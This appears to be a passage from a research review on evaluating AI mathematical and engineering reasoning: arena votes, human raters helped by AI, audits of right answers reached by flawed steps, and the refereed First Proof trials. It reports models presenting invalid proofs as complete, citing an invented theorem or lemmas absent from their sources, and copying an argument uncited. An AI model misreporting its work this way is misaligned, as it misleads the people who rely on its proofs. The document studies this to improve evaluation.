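A leaderboard can rank models sensibly even if single votes are poor evidence, because some of the noise averages out over thousands of votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that, in a small sample, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but the ratings of the ten models still had a correlation of 0.73 with their benchmark progress. Such ratings can help someone choose a model, but they don't show whether a particular argument is valid.

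Citations test more directly whether voters check the support for a claim. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web, found that irrelevant citations helped a response almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. Length had only a little over half the effect there that it had on Chatbot Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that adding more citations slightly lowered a response's chance of winning in SciArena's data. The voters' expertise may explain the difference from Search Arena, but the two platforms also attract different questions.

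### Practice and aids

Practice and some kinds of help can improve raters' accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. In a later round, after the same pool had practised the task, individuals reached 82.7%. Part of that gain could come from weaker raters dropping out, since the team did not assign practice at random.

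The team also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, and tested which parts of its output to show people. They focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, where people were more accurate than it was. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did much better on the sentences it judged correctly and significantly worse on those it got wrong, so the overall gain was not significant. After the raters had practised, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate.

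Using a model's own explanation to judge its answer is risky because the explanation is an argument for a conclusion, much like the material that misled these raters. Quoted sources are safer because a reader can use them to reach a different conclusion.

Model-written critiques also have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes, did better than individual people, but people and AI together did not do better than the AI alone.

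Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar problem with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 participants. On the questions where the model was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy was 38.3% with this help and 28.4% without it, while the model alone scored 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Participants improved mostly by adopting the model's good suggestions rather than by learning to catch its bad ones.

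### Overall ratings and step-by-step checks

This evidence counts against using quick overall ratings to test reasoning, but not against human judgment in general, because most of these experiments rely on more careful human judgment to show that the raters were wrong. Readers without a time limit determined the correct answers in QuALITY, the researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study found the crowdworkers' mistakes through their own checks, and high-quality human raters supplied the reference labels for the Gemini sentences.

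Graders who are asked to check each step have a different task from those who give an overall rating, because they have to judge every line. A confident tone can still influence them, but a good conclusion cannot make up for a bad line. The step labels collected by Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. are human judgments of this kind, as are mathematicians' referee reports on research proofs.

People make mistakes in these checks too. In a grading study with 195 participants, accuracy on flawed solutions with right answers was 74.5%, which is high enough for a useful audit. If graders who catch flaws at that rate find none in 300 solutions, the 95% upper bound on the process-error rate is about 1.3%. The bound would be 3.3% if they caught flaws only as often as Wen and colleagues' raters caught wrong answers from the model trained with the general reward.

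None of these experiments had people both rate the same solutions overall and check their steps, or varied only the time limit, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the instructions rather than the extra time. The closest test is another condition in Xu and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and people answered the parts for which its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, though each figure comes from at most about 30 questions. Accuracy did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive, in which case answering them would not have helped people detect the deception.

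## Expert audits of answers marked correct

Several teams have collected solutions with correct final answers and had experts, programs or other models examine the steps. The process-error rates they reported range from under 1% to over 90%. Differences in models and problem difficulty explain some of this spread, but much of it comes from differences in what each team counted as an error.

### Minerva and ProcessBench

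In 2022, Google researchers made an early estimate of how often a language model reaches the right answer through incomplete or incorrect reasoning. They studied the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva, a model they had trained on mathematical web pages and research papers. They read its answers to 100 random questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 20 questions from each of the five difficulty levels. The rate of such answers was under 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average, weighted by how often the model was right at each level, was 8%.

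These figures are rough. They are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers read about 20 correct answers per level. In that case, the 30% is 6 out of 20, with a 95% interval from 12% to 54%. The average also looks better because Minerva 62B was a weak model. It got only 27.6% of MATH right, so its correct answers presumably came mostly from the easier levels. If every level counted equally, the average would be between 11% and 13%.

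For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark 3,400 solutions, half of which had correct final answers. The team wanted to test automatic checkers, but the labels also show how often solutions with correct answers contain errors. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some models broke their text into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs, so the team had another model insert new breaks, aiming for one complete step per paragraph.

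The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam on the task. They looked for the earliest error in each solution, because it is often unclear whether the steps after an error are right. If a model finds *x* = 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing justifications that affected the solution's validity. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions but still told them to check every step.

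Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same result, and it discarded the solution if no three did. The rates rose steeply with difficulty:

| Problems | Right answers read | Containing an error | Process-error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
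| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The process-error rate rose with difficulty for all the models, and none had a notably higher rate than the others. The rate could rise this way even if flawed solutions were no more likely to reach the right answer on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a flawed solution has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer on any problem. The earlier formula linking this chance to accuracy then gives a process-error rate of 2.8% for a model that gets 90% of problems right, and 51% for one that gets 33% right. Models produce fewer valid solutions to hard problems, so flawed solutions make up a larger share of their correct answers. If this is the main reason for the rise, the rate on Olympiad problems should fall as models learn to solve most of them.

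The 51.8% may not hold for current models, because the models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier. The rate also depends on how the sample was chosen. Zheng and colleagues spread it across weak and strong models, so a model that seldom solves an Olympiad problem can count for more than its share in the average. Choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't distort the rate, because they calculated it from the right answers alone.

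The discarded solutions are a bigger source of uncertainty. The team dropped about 30% of all solutions because annotators could not agree, and these probably included a disproportionate number of flawed ones, since annotators who found an error also had to agree on where it began. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones and only 47.8% of the flawed ones. If the team dropped 30% of the right answers on Omni-MATH, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning could have been anywhere from 36% to 66% before discarding.

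### Right answers without valid proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models' right answers came with valid proofs. The team, which includes several of the people behind MathArena, collected 5,062 model-written proofs and recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason, following written guidelines on which minor omissions to accept. For much of the project, they also saw a list of possible problems with the proof from OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict.

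One part of the corpus covers 112 problems from four 2025 competitions that ask only for a final answer. The team kept solutions with the right answer, and the judges checked whether the working proved it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When the team also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, leaving o3 with correct proofs for 59.5% of its answers. Depending on whether these drops are percentages or percentage points, the process-error rate is 8% or 9% for Gemini and between 30% and 33% for o3.

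Errors by the judges make Gemini's rate less certain than o3's. Two judges independently marked about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If judges are as likely to pass a flawed proof as to fail a sound one, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Correcting for this lowers Gemini's rate from 9% to about 4%, but o3's only from 33% to 31%. However, Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked. If the judges' only mistakes were missed errors, they caught roughly 91% of flawed proofs, and Gemini's rate would be nearer 10%.

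In an example from elsewhere in the corpus, DeepSeek-R1 reached a true conclusion through an invalid step. It was working on a sum that is always at least 2. It correctly showed that the sum is at least 3 − *S*/3, where *S* is another expression, and that *S* is at least 3. But the second fact makes 3 − *S*/3 *at most* 2, so the two facts don't prove that the sum is at least 2. The model reached that inequality by writing "≥" instead of "≤". A reader who expects the result to be true could easily miss the reversed sign.

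Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Gemini tended to cite a geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist when it appeared to be stuck, often in solutions unrelated to geometry.

### Inequalities and missing arguments

The largest gaps come from inequality problems, partly because the right answer is often easy to guess. A problem might ask for the largest *C* such that *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) for all positive *a* and *b*. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 shows that *C* cannot exceed 2, and 2 is the right answer. But this example doesn't prove that the inequality holds with *C* = 2 for every other *a* and *b*.

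In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had IMO-level medallists write 200 new problems for a benchmark called IneqMath. In about half, the task is to find the best constant, and in the rest it is to determine which relation holds between two expressions. Four LLM judges, rather than experts, examined the steps of each solution. Each judge checked for one kind of flaw: generalising from a few examples, skipping necessary steps, using decimal approximations where exact values were needed, or making arithmetic errors. A solution earned credit only if its answer was right and all four judges passed it.

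| Model | Right answer | Right answer and all judges satisfied | Implied process-error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Across all 29 models, the judges found missing steps in 85% of solutions and unjustified generalisation in about 60%, but arithmetic errors in only 7%. These rates therefore mostly reflect arguments the models left out. Penalising this is fair, because the prompt asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". But Grok 3 mini's rate of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of its right answers contain a false statement.

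The judges' own mistakes probably don't explain the size of the drop. On 80 human-labelled solutions, the missing-steps judge agreed with the labels 96% of the time and the arithmetic judge only 71%. The arithmetic judge passed 91% of Grok 3 mini's solutions, while the missing-steps judge passed 19.5%, so the more reliable judge rejected far more solutions. The 80 solutions came from a development set that includes problems the experts had found easier, so the judges may be less accurate on the test problems.

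A limit of 10,000 tokens also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7% of the answers right under this limit, but 43% of its solutions earned full credit in a later experiment on 40 of the problems. With more tokens, o3's score for fully sound solutions rose to about 31%. Under the low limit, o3 probably got right answers mainly on problems it could solve quickly, which may have lowered its process-error rate.

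### Right answers from repeated attempts

A model that tries a problem many times also has more chances to reach the right answer by flawed steps. Researchers often report *pass@N*, the share of problems for which at least one of *N* attempts has the right final answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so one random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including at least one right answer.

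In 2022, the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva reached the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH problems. Its developers inspected cases in which the most common answer was wrong and only one attempt was right, and estimated that 30% of those right answers had flawed reasoning. Excluding flawed solutions, they estimated that the model solved more than 68% of the problems at least once.

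Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in more detail in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, using 90 problems from AIME, 100 from MATH and 100 from Omni-MATH. Annotators read solutions line by line and looked for skipped reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts.

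The annotators found flawed solutions with correct answers at every number of attempts. Both the automatic score and the score after human review generally rose with more attempts, but a gap between them remained. The gap was larger for *pass@N* than for *best-of-N*, in which a reward model picks the one solution that counts. On the AIME, pass@N led best-of-N by a wide margin in the automatic scores, but by much less after the annotators removed flawed solutions. Much of the apparent benefit of a perfect selection method therefore came from flawed solutions.

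Larger models did not always reason more soundly. A Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower process-error rate on the AIME than a general Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more reasoning and made more logical errors. The Llama model once gave the right answer to an AIME problem without showing any intermediate calculations. In another example, a model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when the correct value is about 3.847, and still got the right final answer.

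These rates are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer. When the final answer is correct, no error has made it wrong, so each annotator had to decide which errors were minor. The study also leaves out models trained to produce long chains of thought, which often check and correct their own work.

In programming, a set of tests serves as the answer key. Wang and colleagues cite work by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), who found that true accuracy can fall as a model makes more attempts, because a growing share of the programs that pass the tests are wrong. This differs from a process error because the program itself is wrong. It would fail on other inputs, but the tests are too weak to show it.

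### Engineering problems with known intermediate values

The newest results come from engineering. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose 2026 version tests eleven recent models. Experts wrote 150 templates covering chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes a question and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity. In one template, the problem is to calculate the flow of water through a channel, and the program records the area, wetted perimeter and hydraulic radius as intermediate quantities. The team generated 15 problems from each template, or 2,250 in total.

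An error in a template would affect all 15 of its problems, so three experts per branch reviewed the templates. They solved one problem from each template by hand before seeing its solution. The team also hid four faulty templates in each branch, and every expert rejected all of them. After six rounds of review and correction, the experts had unanimously approved all 150 templates.

The main test for flawed steps is a program that recalculates the arithmetic shown in a response, using the numbers the model wrote, and flags any result that is not correctly rounded. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the true value is 0.95263. Such a small error can easily leave a final answer within the benchmark's tolerance, usually about 0.2%.

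| Model | Accuracy on final answers | Right answers with flagged arithmetic | Calculations checked per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
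| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 get almost the same share of final answers right, but the program flagged Claude's right answers more than 20 times as often. This is partly because Claude shows more of its arithmetic, which gives the program more to check. A large gap remains after dividing the flagged share by the number of calculations, which gives roughly 2.7% per calculation for Claude and 0.2% for DeepSeek. Qwen3 has the highest flagged share in the table, but its rate per calculation is 2.3%, slightly below Claude's.

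Most of the flags are real errors. An expert gave a verdict on 189 of them and confirmed 171, or 90%. That sample included calculations from wrong answers, where slips may be easier to find. In a separate study limited to right answers, 82% of the program's flags were correct. Gull and colleagues also considered whether models were carrying extra digits they didn't show, which would make a correct calculation look wrong. Hidden digits explained only 12 of the 3,077 flags on right answers.

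The arithmetic program misses more flawed steps than it finds. Fifteen engineers labelled every step of 300 responses from five other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the right answers, they identified 178 flawed steps, 175 of them calculation slips. The program and an LLM judge together found 36% of these steps. The version of the program used for the main results found 43% on its own. Of the judge's 15 flags on right answers, 8 were false alarms.

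The flagged shares are therefore closer to lower limits on the process-error rates than to estimates of them. After removing false alarms, the program caught a real error in roughly 19% to 22% of Qwen3's correct answers. If each flawed solution contained one flawed step and the program caught 43% of those steps, the true rate would be at least 44%. The true rate is probably lower than this, because flawed steps often occur together, which makes the program more likely to catch at least one.

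Arithmetic checks also can't detect a misstated rule when the calculation is right. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule in each without changing any digits. In one, the text defined the hydraulic radius as the perimeter divided by the area, but the calculation correctly divided the area by the perimeter. The programs caught none of the 60 errors. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8 when it judged the altered steps, and Grok 4.6, the best of the four LLM judges, caught 22. The engineers found few errors of this kind in unaltered solutions with correct answers, but a student who studied such a solution would learn the wrong rule.

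On a subset of 450 problems, turning on reasoning before answering cut the share of correct answers flagged for slips from 11.7% to 2.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.5% to 6.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Access to a Python interpreter made less difference, partly because GPT-5.4 mini used it on only 18% of the problems. The checks cover only the response that the user sees, not any separate reasoning text, so a slip could be an error in copying out a calculation that the model had already done correctly.

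Scoring by final answers can also make reasoning look worse than it is, because a model that sets up a problem correctly and makes an error on the last line gets the same zero as one that uses the wrong physics. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models included about half of the correct intermediate values (46% to 59%), while chance would account for at most 17.5%. Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models attributed most of them to calculation errors.

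### Comparing the rates

The table below compares the results. The last column gives process-error rates, except for *EngTrace*, where the figures are shares of correct answers that a program flagged.

| Study | Problems | Models | Who or what judged | What counted as an error | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minerva's developers | MATH, five levels | Minerva 62B (2022) | The researchers | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% (30% at the hardest level) |
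| Zheng and colleagues | Grade school to Olympiad | 12 open models (2024 or earlier) | Experts with doctoral-level knowledge | Any error, including missing justification | 3.5% to 51.8% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Final-answer competitions | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (2025) | Former Olympiad competitors | Failure to give a valid proof, with some omissions allowed | About 8% and 30% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Olympiad inequalities | Five reasoning models (2024–2025) | Four LLM judges | Missing steps, reliance on examples, approximation or arithmetic | 43% to 92% |
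| Gull and colleagues | Textbook engineering | 11 models (mostly 2026) | A program | Arithmetic that doesn't match the numbers shown | 0.6% to 23.2% |

The safest comparisons are within a row. The *ProcessBench* experts applied the same instructions to all four sets of problems, so the rise with difficulty is probably real. The difference between Gemini and o3 in the *Open Proof Corpus* is also good evidence, because the same judges marked anonymous solutions to the same kind of problem. The *EngTrace* figures can support comparisons between models that show a similar amount of arithmetic, though the program's accuracy varies by model. An expert confirmed 19 of 20 flags for Claude Sonnet 5 but 12 of 19 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

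Comparisons between rows can mislead. Minerva's 8% and the 18.8% from *ProcessBench* both come from MATH, but the difference doesn't show that models got worse between 2022 and 2024. The newer models probably solved more of the hard problems, where correct answers with flawed reasoning are more common, and the two teams may have treated missing steps differently.

Even the ranking of two models can change between studies. In the *Open Proof Corpus*, o3 had notably fewer valid proofs than o4-mini, but on IneqMath o3's process-error rate was 43%, against 76% for o4-mini. The token limit may explain part of this reversal, since it left o3 with fewer right answers, and the judges and problems also differed. Rates from mathematics and textbook engineering are a particularly poor guide to medicine, where physicians would have to judge whether the findings support a diagnosis and might reasonably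 disagree.

Newer models probably make far fewer of these errors on Olympiad problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98% for written proofs on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which would be unlikely if its process-error rate were near 50%. However, the contest has only six problems, too few for a precise rate.

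## Refereed trials on research mathematics

Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems aren't designed to be solvable in a few hours, and checking a proof of one can take an expert days. AI systems have solved several open problems, but announcements of these successes don't show how often the systems fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that developers rarely disclose which other problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much human help the system had. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids this selective reporting in its formal rounds by choosing ten problems in advance, running the systems itself and having experts judge every proof.

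### From informal discussion to peer review

The problems are statements that mathematicians have proved in their own research but have not yet made public. A system can search the internet for related work but can't find the solution there. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten problems in *First Proof* in February 2026 and published the solutions about a week later. Anyone could try the problems with any system and discuss the results on a public forum. Nobody formally graded the proofs or verified that the systems had worked without human help. The organisers said the list was not a benchmark, partly because it had no formal grading scheme.

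The second batch, in June 2026, replaced this informal consensus with something close to journal review. According to Nature, it was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten, so the scores are for problems that had already withstood a quick attempt.

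The organisers then ran four systems for up to 24 hours each, with no human input. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times to develop and check a proof. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, and Moonshot, from UCLA, relied mostly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four systems produced 39 submissions rather than 40 because server errors at OpenAI stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6.

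Thirty experts, three for each problem, refereed the submissions. Two or three of them reported on each one, knowing it only by an animal name. Editors then used the reports to give it one of four grades:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: a flaw in carrying out the strategy needs significant work.
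- *Reject*: it is unclear whether the strategy can be saved.

When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the editors told them to ask themselves whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without further review. The editors also ruled that a correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. Style could therefore affect these grades much less than it could the quick ratings in earlier experiments.

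### Results of the second batch

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
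| 6. Lattice theory | No submission | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passes (flawless or minor) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed Problem 6 too, since it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) therefore gives the best score as "six or seven". The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of Momus's run, so its single pass may understate its ability.

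The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. Problem 6 had taken its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, and two systems solved it essentially without flaws. Problem 4 had taken its contributor, Larry Guth, about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made substantial progress. The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz, adapts his published theorem about paper Möbius bands, and all three passing proofs adapted his published argument to the new setting. ProofCouncil followed that argument line by line in places without citing it.

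Four problems were yes-or-no questions, so their answers could have been graded with an answer key. According to the editors' summaries, twelve submissions argued for the right answer, excluding two that were explicitly presented as unproved. Eight of the twelve passed, so the process-error rate was at least 33%. It could be higher, because a proof that needs minor revisions can still contain a small error. The sample is tiny, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 65%, and even that range assumes the submissions are independent, although three of the four failures came from Problem 8.

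### The hardest step

The referees repeatedly found submissions that worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail but skipped over the most difficult step. Some proofs justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", while others cited a paper that did not contain the claim.

GPT-5.5 Pro's submission on Problem 5 shows how small the gap can look. The problem concerns heat flow with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is zero. An *invariant measure* of this process is a probability distribution such that, if the starting state follows it, so does the state at any later time. The task was to prove or disprove that the process has at most one invariant measure, which it does.

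The model presented a complete proof of this. It first showed that an invariant measure μ exists, which is fairly easy and already known. To show that μ is the only one, it used a property called *absolute continuity*. Roughly, this means that if μ gives a set of states zero probability, the process has zero chance of being in that set later. The proof identified this property as the key point and cited a published result for it. But one referee explained that the proof stated the property for every starting state, when it should have stated it only for almost every one. "Almost every" allows exceptions if μ gives them zero probability.

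A process with only two states, A and B, shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose the process never leaves the state it starts in, and let μ put all its probability on A. From A, the process never reaches B, so the property holds there. It fails from B, but B has zero probability under μ, so the property still holds for almost every starting state. Yet there is a second invariant measure, which puts all its probability on B. Requiring the property for every starting state would rule this measure out, because a process that started in B would then have no chance of being in B later. The model had to prove that there is no second invariant measure, and the weaker property is not enough to show this.

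All three referees recommended rejection although the answer was right, and the editors noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by proving absolute continuity instead of citing it. It showed that the extra push had a small enough effect that the process kept the absolute continuity of a simpler process without the push. Its approach differed from the contributors' own, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

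Other gaps were easier to see. On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem. On Problem 3, both Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro built their proofs on two lemmas that their cited sources did not contain. The referees found a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of one of GPT-5.5 Pro's lemmas would settle an open conjecture.

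### Agreement between referees and the cost of checking

Slightly more than half of the editors' summaries report a unanimous recommendation, and only two describe a split. On Problem 1, one referee rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless, while the other asked for minor revisions. On Problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's submission deserved major revisions or rejection. Neither split affected whether the submission passed. Many of the other summaries describe comments rather than individual grades, so the referees may have disagreed in other cases too.

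Agreement between referees doesn't show how many flaws they missed. If each referee independently overlooked a serious flaw in 10% of flawed proofs, both would overlook it in only 1%. But a subtle flaw that fools one expert is more likely to fool another, and the referees were allowed to ask each other for clarification, so the true figure would be between 1% and 10%. The organisers could measure it by hiding proofs with known errors among the submissions, as the *EngTrace* team did with its faulty templates, but their account of the second batch describes no such test.

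The checking required at least 78 reports and a two-day meeting at Harvard. In Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organiser Mohammed Abouzaid names "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings. Even a flawless proof could be slow to read. One referee of Moonshot's solution to Problem 6 found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's submission on Problem 10.

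Producing the proofs was cheap by comparison, at least for a single model. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems. Moonshot cost $4,799, 41 times as much, and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost $3,186, and its extra passes on Problems 3 and 5 suggest that spending more can help.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

Systems received no credit in the June grades for admitting failure. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil made some progress and clearly stated that it had not proved the result, while GPT-5.5 Pro presented an invented theorem as established. The editors rejected both, although GPT-5.5 Pro's submission is much worse for a mathematician who might rely on the proof.

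The third batch, in October 2026, introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar procedure, with human proofs of up to 12 pages and about 30 referees, who now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, explain that referees score correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank, and that an average score of at least 0.5 counts as correct.

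Under ordinary accuracy, a wrong answer and a blank both score 0, so a system loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a valid proof scores 1, a blank 0 and an invalid proof −1. Submitting a proof that has a probability *p* of being valid then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so a system should submit only when *p* is above one half. The score therefore depends on how well the system can recognise its own failures as well as on how many problems it can solve. If the penalty for an invalid proof is *c* points, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*), so a 9-point penalty raises it to 90%.

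The table shows how many problems each system got right. The last column is a simplified score that gives 1 for each correct submission and −1 for any other. The referees used a finer scale.

| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct | Simplified score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 4 | −2 |
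| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege, a workflow from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems. Its accuracy was 30%, below MerLean's 40%, but it scores higher on the simplified score because it submitted two wrong proofs and MerLean submitted six. Even though Siege declined half the problems, its submissions were correct less often than those of the best systems. Three of its five were correct, compared with nine of ten for ProofCouncil and seven of ten for GPT-6 Astra.

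Whether Siege was right to decline five problems depends on the proofs it would otherwise have submitted. If three of the five had been correct, its simplified score would have risen by one point, and if only two had been correct, it would have fallen by one. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so none was beyond current AI, but Siege may still have judged its own attempts correctly. Humanize answered every question, and all of its answers contained major errors. A system that recognised those errors could have scored zero by declining to answer.

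Scoring the three qualities separately also showed that a correct proof could be badly presented. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, though nine of the ten were correct.

### What ten problems can show

Referees can judge whether a new argument works, which neither an answer key nor a preference vote can do, and their published reports let other mathematicians dispute the verdict. The counts of correct proofs are much less informative as success rates, because there were only ten problems. Even if those problems were a random sample, seven correct proofs would give a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%, and nine would give about 55% to nearly 100%.

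Testing systems on the same problems makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the uncertainty. In the third batch, ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra did not, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil did not. If the two systems were equally good, four problems that only one of them solved would split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's average on that last problem was 0.67, which suggests that its referees did not all give the same score, so one stricter referee might have changed the count. Jiang and colleagues report that their own system also solved nine of the ten, but an AI verifier judged the proofs and no expert has graded them.

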